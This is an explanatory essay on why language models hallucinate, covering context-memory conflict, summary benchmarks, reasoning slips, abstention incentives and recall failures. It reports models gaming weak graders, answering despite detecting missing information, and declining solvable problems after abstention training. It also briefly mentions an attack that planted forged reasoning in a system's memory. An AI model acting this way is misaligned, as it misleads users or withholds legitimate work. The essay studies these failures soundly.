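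An irrelevant document can also stop a model from recalling what it knows. *Three Regimes* describes work by Cheng and colleagues (2024), who put irrelevant passages in front of questions that models could answer correctly on their own. Across six models, the original answer disappeared in more than 60% of cases. For example, a text about medieval poetry could stop a model from naming the director of *The Dark Knight*. Memory and the prompt thus both influence each word a model writes, and whichever influence is stronger determines the word.

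Researchers partly understand how this competition works inside a transformer. Its attention heads carry information from earlier text to the word the model is about to write, while its feed-forward layers hold much of what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* draws on work by Sun and colleagues (2025), which identified two ways a model can fail to follow the document. Some attention heads may not retain the relevant passage as the model writes, or the feed-forward layers may overwrite that passage with stored knowledge. In the lease example, the attention heads would have to keep "20th" available until the model writes the date, even though the feed-forward layers make "1st" more likely.

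This suggests that engineers could fix the problem by finding the heads that favour memory and turning them down. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) explains why this is difficult. Yu and colleagues (2023) had found heads that promoted either memory or context, but Li and colleagues (2025) showed that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly. The effects of adjusting individual heads also don't reliably add up when several are adjusted at once. An adjustment that makes a model follow the document on the due date might therefore have no effect on its answer about the rent, or make that answer less accurate.

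A model can be confident even when its memory conflicts with the document. If the two influence its answer about equally, the answer may vary between attempts, and a consistency check or an incentive to abstain could catch the error. But the model gives the wrong date every time if memory has a much stronger influence. A model can also choose confidently between two supplied documents that conflict, as in Hintsanen's small test.

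### When the model misreads a clear document

With long inputs, the model must find the right passage among thousands of others, and models are known to make less use of information in the middle of a text. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Mistral-Large-3 answered 90.2% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens when the answer was in a single document. At 200,000 tokens it answered 80.5% correctly, so its error rate roughly doubled although the input still contained every answer. In some of these errors, the model may have missed the passage and wrongly said that the document doesn't give the answer, rather than misstating what the passage says.

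Summaries can also contradict their source because they have to be shorter, and qualifications are easy to cut. "The rent rises to £1,260" is shorter than "the landlord may raise the rent to £1,260", and reads better. Rewarding abstention helps elsewhere by encouraging the model to leave out doubtful material, but here the sentence is false because the model left out "may".

The best-known test of summaries comes from Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations and grades models with its own detector. For the version it launched in November 2025, Vectara collected more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. It prompts each model to use only the passage, make no inferences and stay within 20% of the original length. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

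Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with 3.3% of its summaries failing. Several stronger models failed more often, including Gemini 3 Pro (13.6%) and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 (all above 10%). The rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. All these models are now about a year old.

Vectara's prompt lets the model decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient, and refusals do not count against its hallucination rate. The published ranking includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles, so the option to decline did not prevent these errors. It could hardly have done so, because the articles contained enough to summarize. The rate does not distinguish between kinds of error, so a summary that adds a true fact from the model's memory could count the same as one that reverses the source's meaning.

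FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of tasks. People wrote the requests, which ask for summaries, rewritten documents and answers to questions, and excluded tasks that need mathematics or logical reasoning. A response passes only if the document supports every claim in it. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 1,719 examples and that the best early score was 83.6%, by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

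A model could satisfy that rule by writing almost nothing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the benchmark's current version, gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this answer, but the benchmark fails the response because it does not address the request. The benchmark therefore gives no credit for being vague, which is a common way of abstaining in long answers.

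Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge the responses, and the benchmark averages their scores. The developers compared the models' judgments with human ratings of 320 responses. People found unsupported claims in 68 of them, according to counts reconstructed from the published accuracy figures.

| Judge | Faulty responses caught (of 68) | Sound responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
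| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

On average, the judges failed about 30% of the responses, while people failed 21%. More than half of the responses each judge failed were sound. The benchmark may still rank models usefully, but its scores are poor estimates of how often a model misrepresents a document.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Vectara's results suggest that models that reason at length before answering are less faithful, since several of the models above 10% were of this type. This may be because they draw more inferences, which Vectara's prompt forbids.

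A second leaderboard linked to Vectara, FaithJudge, gives different results. It shows its judge examples that people have already labeled. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had hallucination rates of 6.7% and 9.8%, lower than GPT-4.1 at 11.9% and GPT-4o at 15.9%. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, had a rate of 12.5%.

The two tests don't settle the question, because they use different judges and mostly different models, and neither compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Training seems to matter more when the source is missing, since o3 and gpt-5-thinking both reason before answering, but their results on the deleted images differed by a factor of almost ten.

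### Can developers reward faithfulness instead?

Better incentives can include more than rewards for abstention. If models misread documents, a developer can reward them for reading correctly, which can also address errors that the models make with confidence.

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about the lease, giving 1 point for the right due date, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong date. The model writes "the 20th", which is right, in nine attempts out of ten and "the 1st" in the tenth. Answering scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, so a model with a correct estimate of its own accuracy should never abstain here, and the incentive to abstain doesn't remove the error. But the training algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the average, so it shifts the model from "the 1st" towards "the 20th". It would do this even if abstaining scored no better than a wrong date.

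Training a model to answer from a document is more promising than training it on birthdays it has never seen, because the right date is in the prompt and at least some attempts will probably find it. If none does, the model can improve only through what it learns from other documents.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that gave credit for a long answer only if every claim in it had support. This made answers about supplied documents much more faithful but also about half as long. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from leaving claims out, and the results don't show how much came from reading the documents more accurately.

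The reward also depends on the grader. Let q be the share of unfaithful responses that the grader fails, and r the share of faithful ones that it fails by mistake. If passing earns 1 point and failing costs L points, a faithful response earns 1 − r(1 + L) on average and an unfaithful one earns 1 − q(1 + L). The advantage of being faithful is

$$(q - r)(1 + L).$$

When a model can choose between a faithful answer and an unfaithful one, the faithful answer scores better as long as q is larger than r. With a perfect grader, its advantage is 1 + L. For the two FACTS judges, q − r is about 0.32 and 0.40, so either would provide only about a third of that advantage, but would still favor the faithful answer. A weak check on citations, by contrast, can make inventing a citation score better than giving none.

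That holds on average, but a model may learn during training which errors the grader misses. If the grader often overlooks a dropped "may", training will do little to make the model keep it. Documents generated from a database, like Roig's, would avoid this because software can compare each answer with the original fact. But these documents follow templates, and a model that reads them perfectly might still make mistakes on a real lease.

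Rewarding faithfulness can also go too far. If a typing error puts the rent at £12,000 a month, a perfectly faithful summary repeats it. A more useful summary would give the figure and point out that it looks wrong. In the 96% of cases where models followed a planted contradiction, they gave the right response for someone who wanted the document's answer, but the same behaviour makes it easy to mislead a model with a false document.

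Rewards of this kind can correct document errors that rewarding abstention cannot. Credit for "the document does not say" can remove the invented deposit, but to correct the due date and the rent, the developer has to reward the right reading, which requires a grader that can recognise it.

### Quoting the source before answering

Users can reduce some of these errors without retraining the model by asking it to copy the relevant passage before it answers. If the model has just written "due on the 20th of each month", the date appears right before its answer. This should help with long documents, and it should also make the model more likely to rely on the document than on what it learned in training. Prompting guides recommend something similar for long inputs.

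Quoting also helps when the document doesn't state the requested value. If a lease has no deposit clause, a model that looks for one to copy will find none. It might still invent one, as models have invented quotations from court cases, but software can search the lease for the exact words and reject the quotation if they aren't there. Unlike a reward for saying "I don't know", this check works however confident the model is.

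In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that the AI model Claude wrote in October 2026, Hetzscholdt proposes requiring quotations and a report of what the system read. The report addresses the problem that a file can fail to load without warning. For instance, a scanned contract may contain no readable text, or the system may cut off its last pages. The essay does not measure how much quoting would help.

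Quoting helps less with misreadings. A model can copy "the landlord may raise the rent" correctly and still conclude that the rent will rise, just as models cite real papers for claims that those papers do not support. The quotation at least lets a reader notice the difference without searching the whole lease. But for a summary of a sixty-page document, the reader would have to compare dozens of quotations with the claims beside them. Even an exact quotation can mislead if another passage changes its meaning. If an amendment at the back of the lease moves the due date to the 5th and a model quotes only the original clause, the quotation will match the lease but the model will still give the wrong date.

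## Why do models slip in their reasoning?

A model can read a monthly rent of £1,200 correctly from a lease and still get the yearly total wrong. This is a reasoning slip because the model started from correct premises.

Researchers disagree about whether to call a slip in reasoning a hallucination. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and company reports, uses the word for any generated content that lacks support in the material a task relies on, including invalid inferences. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes slips as failures of execution, in which the model has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. Most slips fit the usual definition of a hallucination, because the model presents a wrong result as true.

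How to repair an error depends on where it started. In one case that Yu and colleagues analyse, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, got three more remainders wrong, multiplied them and arrived at 27. The right answer is 3. Looking up a source would not have helped, since the model had all the numbers it needed. By contrast, an error that looks like bad reasoning can start with a misread problem, as when models colouring the points of a network invent a link between two points and then reason correctly from it.

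### Counting letters

Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to give only the number if they knew it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7.

The prompt contained the word DEEPSEEK, so the models had all the information they needed to count its Ds. But language models process text in chunks called tokens, and they receive DEEPSEEK as something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out, compared each letter with D and got the correct answer, 1.

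A reward for abstaining might have caught V3's mistake, because its answers varied between attempts. The user would then have received "I don't know" in reply to a question that a few hundred more tokens of reasoning can answer. Abstaining would have hidden the weakness, and spelling out the word removed it. (The request for no commentary probably made things worse, since it left V3 no room to spell.)

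A transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it produces the next token. Some problems, such as deciding whether a large number is prime, need more. Writing out steps helps because each step stores an intermediate result that the model can use in the next step.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Every extra step is also another chance to go wrong. If each step is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

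An abstention incentive handles this badly. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that considers only its confidence in the current step will never stop, since each step is 99% likely to be right. It would have to track the accumulated risk and decline the task when pⁿ falls below the threshold t, which happens when

$$n > \frac{\ln t}{\ln p}.$$

The table gives the longest task that a model should still answer at two thresholds.

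| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Longest task at t = 0.5 | Longest task at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 68 steps | 28 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 692 steps | 287 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,876 steps |

Even with perfect tracking, the 99% model can avoid wrong answers on 100-step tasks only by declining them. Declining 100 such tasks avoids 63 wrong answers but loses 37 right ones. If the model's error rate per step were a tenth as high, it would get 90 of them right. Sinha and colleagues stress that once a model is accurate on single steps, gains that look negligible on a short test greatly lengthen the tasks it can finish.

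The formula assumes that an error is equally likely at every step, whatever came before, and that models never notice and correct their mistakes. Real models violate both assumptions. The first can make the estimate too optimistic and the second too pessimistic, so the formula is a guide to how risk accumulates but a poor forecast for any particular model.

### When one mistake leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) showed early on that errors depend on one another. GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime and justified this by factoring it as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 recognised that 13 does not divide 9677.

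Researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, American senators and flight connections. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working out the answer, and then produced an explanation to match. When shown the false claims from these explanations in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%.

GPT-4 answered only about 17% of the questions correctly, but this figure exaggerates its weakness. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a model biased towards the other answer would score far below half. The recognition rates are more informative because they show that the models often had the knowledge to reject a claim they had just made, and so could have done better than abstain.

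Asking the models to think step by step removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures, it made a false claim that it could recognise as false on its own. Reasoning before answering prevented many wrong first words, but an early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as one.

Both models are long out of date. Sinha and colleagues used newer ones and a task designed to test only execution, so the prompt supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan. It included a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In every turn the researchers gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

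All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without extended reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the task, contrary to the simple formula.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to vary how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes, so length alone did some harm. They did worse still as the share of planted errors rose. The scoring counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the models were making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward. Larger models handled length better but remained susceptible to their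 own errors.

Extended reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. This may be because they did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. For models without extended reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

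Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. If errors were independent and uncorrected, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per step. The task is artificial, and adding many numbers at once allows shortcuts that a truly sequential problem would not, but these results, now more than a year old, rule out any low fixed limit on the length of reasoning.

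**Confident errors.** *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that when small Qwen3 models wrote long answers, an unsupported factual claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too. The likelihood rose by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters.

The title overstates the problem. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% for the smallest model to 29% for the larger one. Multiplying by the two factors gives a chance after an unsupported claim of about 80% for the smallest model and 50% for the larger one. The larger model was more reliable in both situations, but an unsupported claim raised its chance of making another by a larger proportion.

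Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for the later fabrications in a run than for the first. There were almost four times as many later fabrications as first ones. A model that abstains when in doubt may therefore stop the first error, but if it doesn't, the errors that follow show weaker signs of doubt. This evidence comes from one author's work on small models and concerns facts, so it is still unclear whether doubt fades in the same way after a slip in a calculation.

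Yu and colleagues are cautious about how often errors spread in ordinary use. The direct evidence they cite that systems reuse errors comes from one attack, in which researchers planted forged reasoning in a system's memory and the system later used it. They rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in longer reasoning as limited or mixed, because longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to correct itself. In studies of a single model, more reasoning has improved its recall of facts.

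### Does reasoning training discourage abstention?

The training that reduces slips may make models worse at abstaining when a problem has no answer. Developers usually train reasoning on problems with known solutions and reward only a final answer that matches, so abstaining is never rewarded.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. The models often wrote about their uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

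Two pairs of models are little evidence for a general claim, and their training also differed in other ways. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) give better evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, because they trained four models themselves and tested each one before and after. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models declined to answer at most 16% of any set, and usually almost none.

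They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Three of the four models declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable questions in each set, including factual questions unlike the mathematics they had trained on. The fourth model, which was the smallest, barely improved on mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

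This strongly supports the view that rewards influence whether a model abstains. But the corrected error was a failure to notice missing information, which is similar to inventing a deposit for a lease that doesn't mention one. The unanswerable problems had no correct solutions, so the model could not slip in the middle of one.

Switching on reasoning can reduce abstention without further training. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 13 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights and unanswerable questions. Without retrieved documents, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. When models stopped abstaining, they sometimes denied the question's premise instead of answering directly. With documents, reasoning raised the rate of correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points for six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount for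 the other seven models, so the effect depends on the model and the task.

Models may also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. Training on such questions raised the rate for one Qwen3 model from 21.1% to 63.6%. Yet its reasoning identified the gap in 77.8% of cases, so it identified the gap and still answered on at least 14% of the questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models also register internally, without saying so, that a problem has no solution.

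Gu and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training their model to judge whether a question was answerable before either stopping or beginning to solve it. The trained model abstained almost every time it had detected missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) took a related approach after finding that models reasoned at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

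These results do not establish that improving a model's reasoning makes it produce more falsehoods. Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability, with everything else held equal, and found none. They do consider it well supported that rewards can favour answering over abstaining. The missing experiment is to train copies of one base model with randomly assigned rewards, keeping the data, computing budget and tests the same.

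A reward for abstaining can also make a model decline problems it can solve. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The model earned r points for a right answer and b points for "I don't know", whether or not it could have solved the problem. Before training, about 70% of its answers were right, so answering earned more on average as long as 0.70r was greater than b, and under that condition the model kept answering. When the incentive to abstain was much stronger, it declined at least 99% of the problems, including ones it had always solved.

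The best policy would have been to keep answering those problems. But a training update on one problem also changes what the model does on others. If abstaining earned more reward on enough problems, the model could learn to abstain on every problem, and it would then avoid slips only because it had stopped answering.

### How often do the best models still slip?

The best current models rarely make mistakes on well-defined calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

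When the physicists checked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers that had looked wrong, they found that the model was right and the errors were in their own solutions. The model failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. That problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and it involved some play on the wording of the prompt.

Without web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of 50 problems. It rejected two of the other four as impossible, although both had solutions. A rubric that treated those rejections as abstentions would have scored them above ordinary wrong answers. Giving up on a solvable problem can be as serious an error as a wrong answer for a model this capable.

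Weaker models made mistakes of a more familiar kind. GLM 5.3 got a sign wrong early in a set of linked problems and carried the error through them. This was a large part of why it solved fewer problems with web access (21) than without (26). Each model attempted the full set only once under each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

Grading final answers can also miss faults in the reasoning. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reproduce published derivations in theoretical physics and graded the parts of each problem separately. The models got 49% to 68% of the whole problems right. On a second set of problems, they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments even when they had tools. The two studies used different problems, so their scores don't conflict. However, a correct final number is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a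 correct derivation.

### Checking instead of abstaining

As with citations and quotations, checking the work itself can catch errors even when the model doesn't doubt its answer. A one-line program can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A calculator would have shown that 29 is not the remainder of 1024 divided by 33, and the model could then have tried again.

The table shows how much this can help, giving the expected results for 100 of the 100-step tasks at 99% accuracy per step. It assumes that a check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects correct work, and that every retry is a fresh attempt.

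| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| Decline because the task is too long | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Check the final answer, abstain if it fails | 37 | 6 | 57 |
| Check the final answer, start again if it fails | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Check every step, redo a step if it fails | 90 | 10 | 0 |

After a failed check, a model can abstain or retry. Abstaining leaves the fewest errors among the policies that still give answers, but retrying more than doubles the number of right answers. Checking each step works slightly better than checking only at the end, and it avoids repeating the whole task because of one mistake. The estimates overstate the benefit of retrying when a model makes the same mistake every time. After several failed attempts, it is sensible to answer "I don't know".

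The check has to be independent of the error. Yu and colleagues warn that a model reviewing its own answer may repeat the false premise that led to it, and that several sampled answers may share that premise. They also distinguish correcting a step from correcting the result. If a model changes the remainder of 1024 from 29 to 1 but doesn't update the later products, the final answer is still wrong.

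During training, developers can reward correct steps as well as correct final answers, a method called process supervision. This identifies where the model went wrong, which a penalty on the final answer does not. But the grader then has to recognise a bad step, and Wu and colleagues' trained model was worse at judging single steps than whole solutions. A grader may also reject a valid but unusual method. If it checks only whether each step follows from the last, it can approve a valid deduction from a false premise.

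Running code catches many slips, but only those the tests cover. Yu and colleagues describe EvalPlus, a stricter set of programming tests that rejects some programs weaker tests accepted. A program can also pass every test and still not do what the user wanted.

Formal proof goes further, because a program checks every step against the rules of logic. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

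Most reasoning is harder to put in this form. Someone first has to translate the question into a formal statement, and the proof checker can't verify that the translation is faithful. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which software silently repaired a faulty statement while translating it from ordinary mathematics into formal language. The resulting proof can be correct in every line and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

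## Why do models get facts wrong that they know in other settings?

A language model may correctly name the Boardwalk club in Manchester when asked where the rock band Oasis played its first gig, yet name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer "B is A".

Naming the wrong band is a recall failure. On a benchmark, it looks the same as a guess about an unknown fact, but fixing it requires a better way to retrieve a fact the model already has.

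### What it means to know a fact

Researchers use at least four tests of whether a model knows something. The table applies them to Oasis.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Completion | Continue an encyclopedia article that stops just before the name of the club |
| Recall | Answer questions about the gig correctly, however they are worded and in both directions |
| Recognition | Pick the right band or club from a list |
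| Internal knowledge | Show signs of the right answer in its internal activity, even if it never writes it |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that it "knows" a fact means little without the test.

### Stored but out of reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three tests on a large scale. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

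Two of the ten questions test completion. The model receives the article's text up to the bassist's name, typically about 100 words, and either continues the text or answers a question about what comes next. Four questions test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, and one question in each pair stays close to the article's wording while the other uses everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

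Thirteen models answered each question eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, giving more than 4 million answers, which another model graded. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two completion questions without reasoning, and as known if it passed all four recall questions.

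The table shows the results for five models as percentages of facts. It leaves out the 1% or less that a model knew only with reasoning and had failed to complete.

| Model | Not encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
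| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. GPT-5.2 had encoded more than 70% of the facts it failed to recall even with reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, the table implies that share was about 87%.

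Making models larger mainly helped them store more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not known rose from 13% to 32%. Yona and colleagues hold that most progress on factual errors has come from putting more facts into models. (Yona is an author of both papers.) For facts like those in WikiProfile, though, the best models have little left to gain that way.

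WikiProfile contains only facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. So the results don't show that GPT-5 has stored 95% of what people ask about, and they are little evidence of whether it has stored a birthday that appears on a single web page.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was weakest for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But of the facts it had encoded, it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure ones without reasoning, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

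This complicates the explanation that models hallucinate about rare facts because they never learned them. That explanation may still be right for facts that appear only once in the training data, which is the case Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers. Facts from little-read Wikipedia articles probably appear more often, since other sites copy Wikipedia. They seem to be common enough for a model to store but too rare for it to recall reliably.

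Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74%. But when the models could choose from a list, nine of the thirteen did better on the reversed questions than on those in the article's direction, and the other four did about equally well on both. If the models had stored no link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis, a list of bands should not have helped so much.

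Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, though. A model can choose Oasis because it associates the band with Manchester, even if it has no record of the gig. The answers to reversed questions are also often the subject of the article, which may make them easier to spot among alternatives. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people, but a well-known name could still stand out.

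### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

Encoding is defined more loosely than knowing. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two completion questions, but as known only if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any question, whatever its type, and the results are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41%. The model would appear to have a large problem with recall even though the recall questions were no harder for it than the completion questions.

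Real results are not independent, so the distortion is smaller, but it still matters for GPT-5. Under the strict definition, GPT-5 knew about 65% of the facts it had encoded. Combined with the figures for each direction, this means that it passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92% of them, so most of its recall failures were in one direction only. In the article's direction, which is the fairer comparison with completing the article, it failed about 17%, roughly half of the 35% that the strict definition gives.

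The completion test may also overstate what a model has stored. A hundred words about a Glasgow band and its members narrow down who the bassist could be, so a well-informed model might work out the name without having learned that particular fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and switched reasoning off for this test. The smallest model completed only 14% of the facts, so the text alone did not usually reveal the answer. But a model can sometimes make an informed guess without written reasoning, and a larger model has more related knowledge to guess from.

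The main conclusion holds under a stricter pass mark. When Calderon and colleagues required a model to be right almost every time, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts, and reasoning still made more than 10% of them available.

The study did not measure whether the models doubted their wrong answers, which is a more serious limitation for abstention. The prompts told the models to respond only with the answer, which discourages "I don't know". Abstentions and other answers that the grader couldn't mark as right or wrong made up less than 5% of the responses. GPT-5-mini, one of the models tested, abstained on 63% of SimpleQA's harder questions when the prompt did not discourage it.

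The scoring also ignored any abstentions. If a model answered "I don't know" seven times out of eight, its one other answer decided whether it passed the question. If that answer was wrong, the model failed, although a user would have received a hallucination only one time in eight.

A recall failure in WikiProfile may therefore be a confident error or a guess made because the prompt required an answer. The model answered each question eight times, which could have helped to distinguish the two, since repeating the same wrong answer would suggest more confidence than giving a different one each time. But the published results include only how many answers were right.

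### Errors on questions that a model can answer

Adi Simhi of the Technion in Israel and several groups of co-authors have studied models' confidence directly, starting with *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A model counted as knowing an answer only if it was right six times out of six. The researchers then put different text in front of the question.

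Llama correctly answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. When told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox" instead.

The table shows how often each kind of added text led to a wrong answer, as a percentage of the questions the model knew. The ranges cover the three models. The first row comes from Simhi and colleagues' later *HACK* study, which used prompts closer to ordinary requests.

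| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request for help or a standard assistant prompt | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| An instruction to be truthful and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request in the style of a particular person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

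Wrong answers in the prompt caused the most errors, much as a model's earlier mistakes in a long calculation lead to new ones. But even harmless text made the models fail on some questions they had just answered correctly six times.

The story about the student contains some typing errors and includes a statement that guessing is better than giving no answer, because even an attempt can earn partial credit. The models made only slightly more errors with this story than with an instruction to be truthful. If these errors came mainly from a willingness to guess, the difference would probably be larger. This evidence is weak because these were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

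Some of the errors may not come from the added text, because the test of knowledge put three sample questions and answers before the real question, while most of the later prompts included only one. A fair baseline would repeat the plain question with one sample, which the published comparison lacks. A hand check of 40 apparent errors found only one answer that was essentially correct, so the automatic grading was fairly reliable.

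Simhi and colleagues started only with questions that the models had answered correctly, so they could see right answers become wrong but not wrong answers become right. In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates and found no significant difference between formal and everyday wording in 104 comparisons. Both results can be true, because the overall rate stays the same if a new wording makes some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

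### Do these models really have the answer?

Two experiments suggest that these errors differ from errors caused by ignorance. In the first, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to give factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew, depending on the model and the original prompt, but only 1% to 3% of the errors on questions they had never answered correctly.

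The instruction corrected 17% to 34% of errors even when the original prompt had already asked for truthful answers. A second request for accuracy can hardly have given the model new information, so it is more likely that any change to the prompt alters which known facts the model happens to miss.

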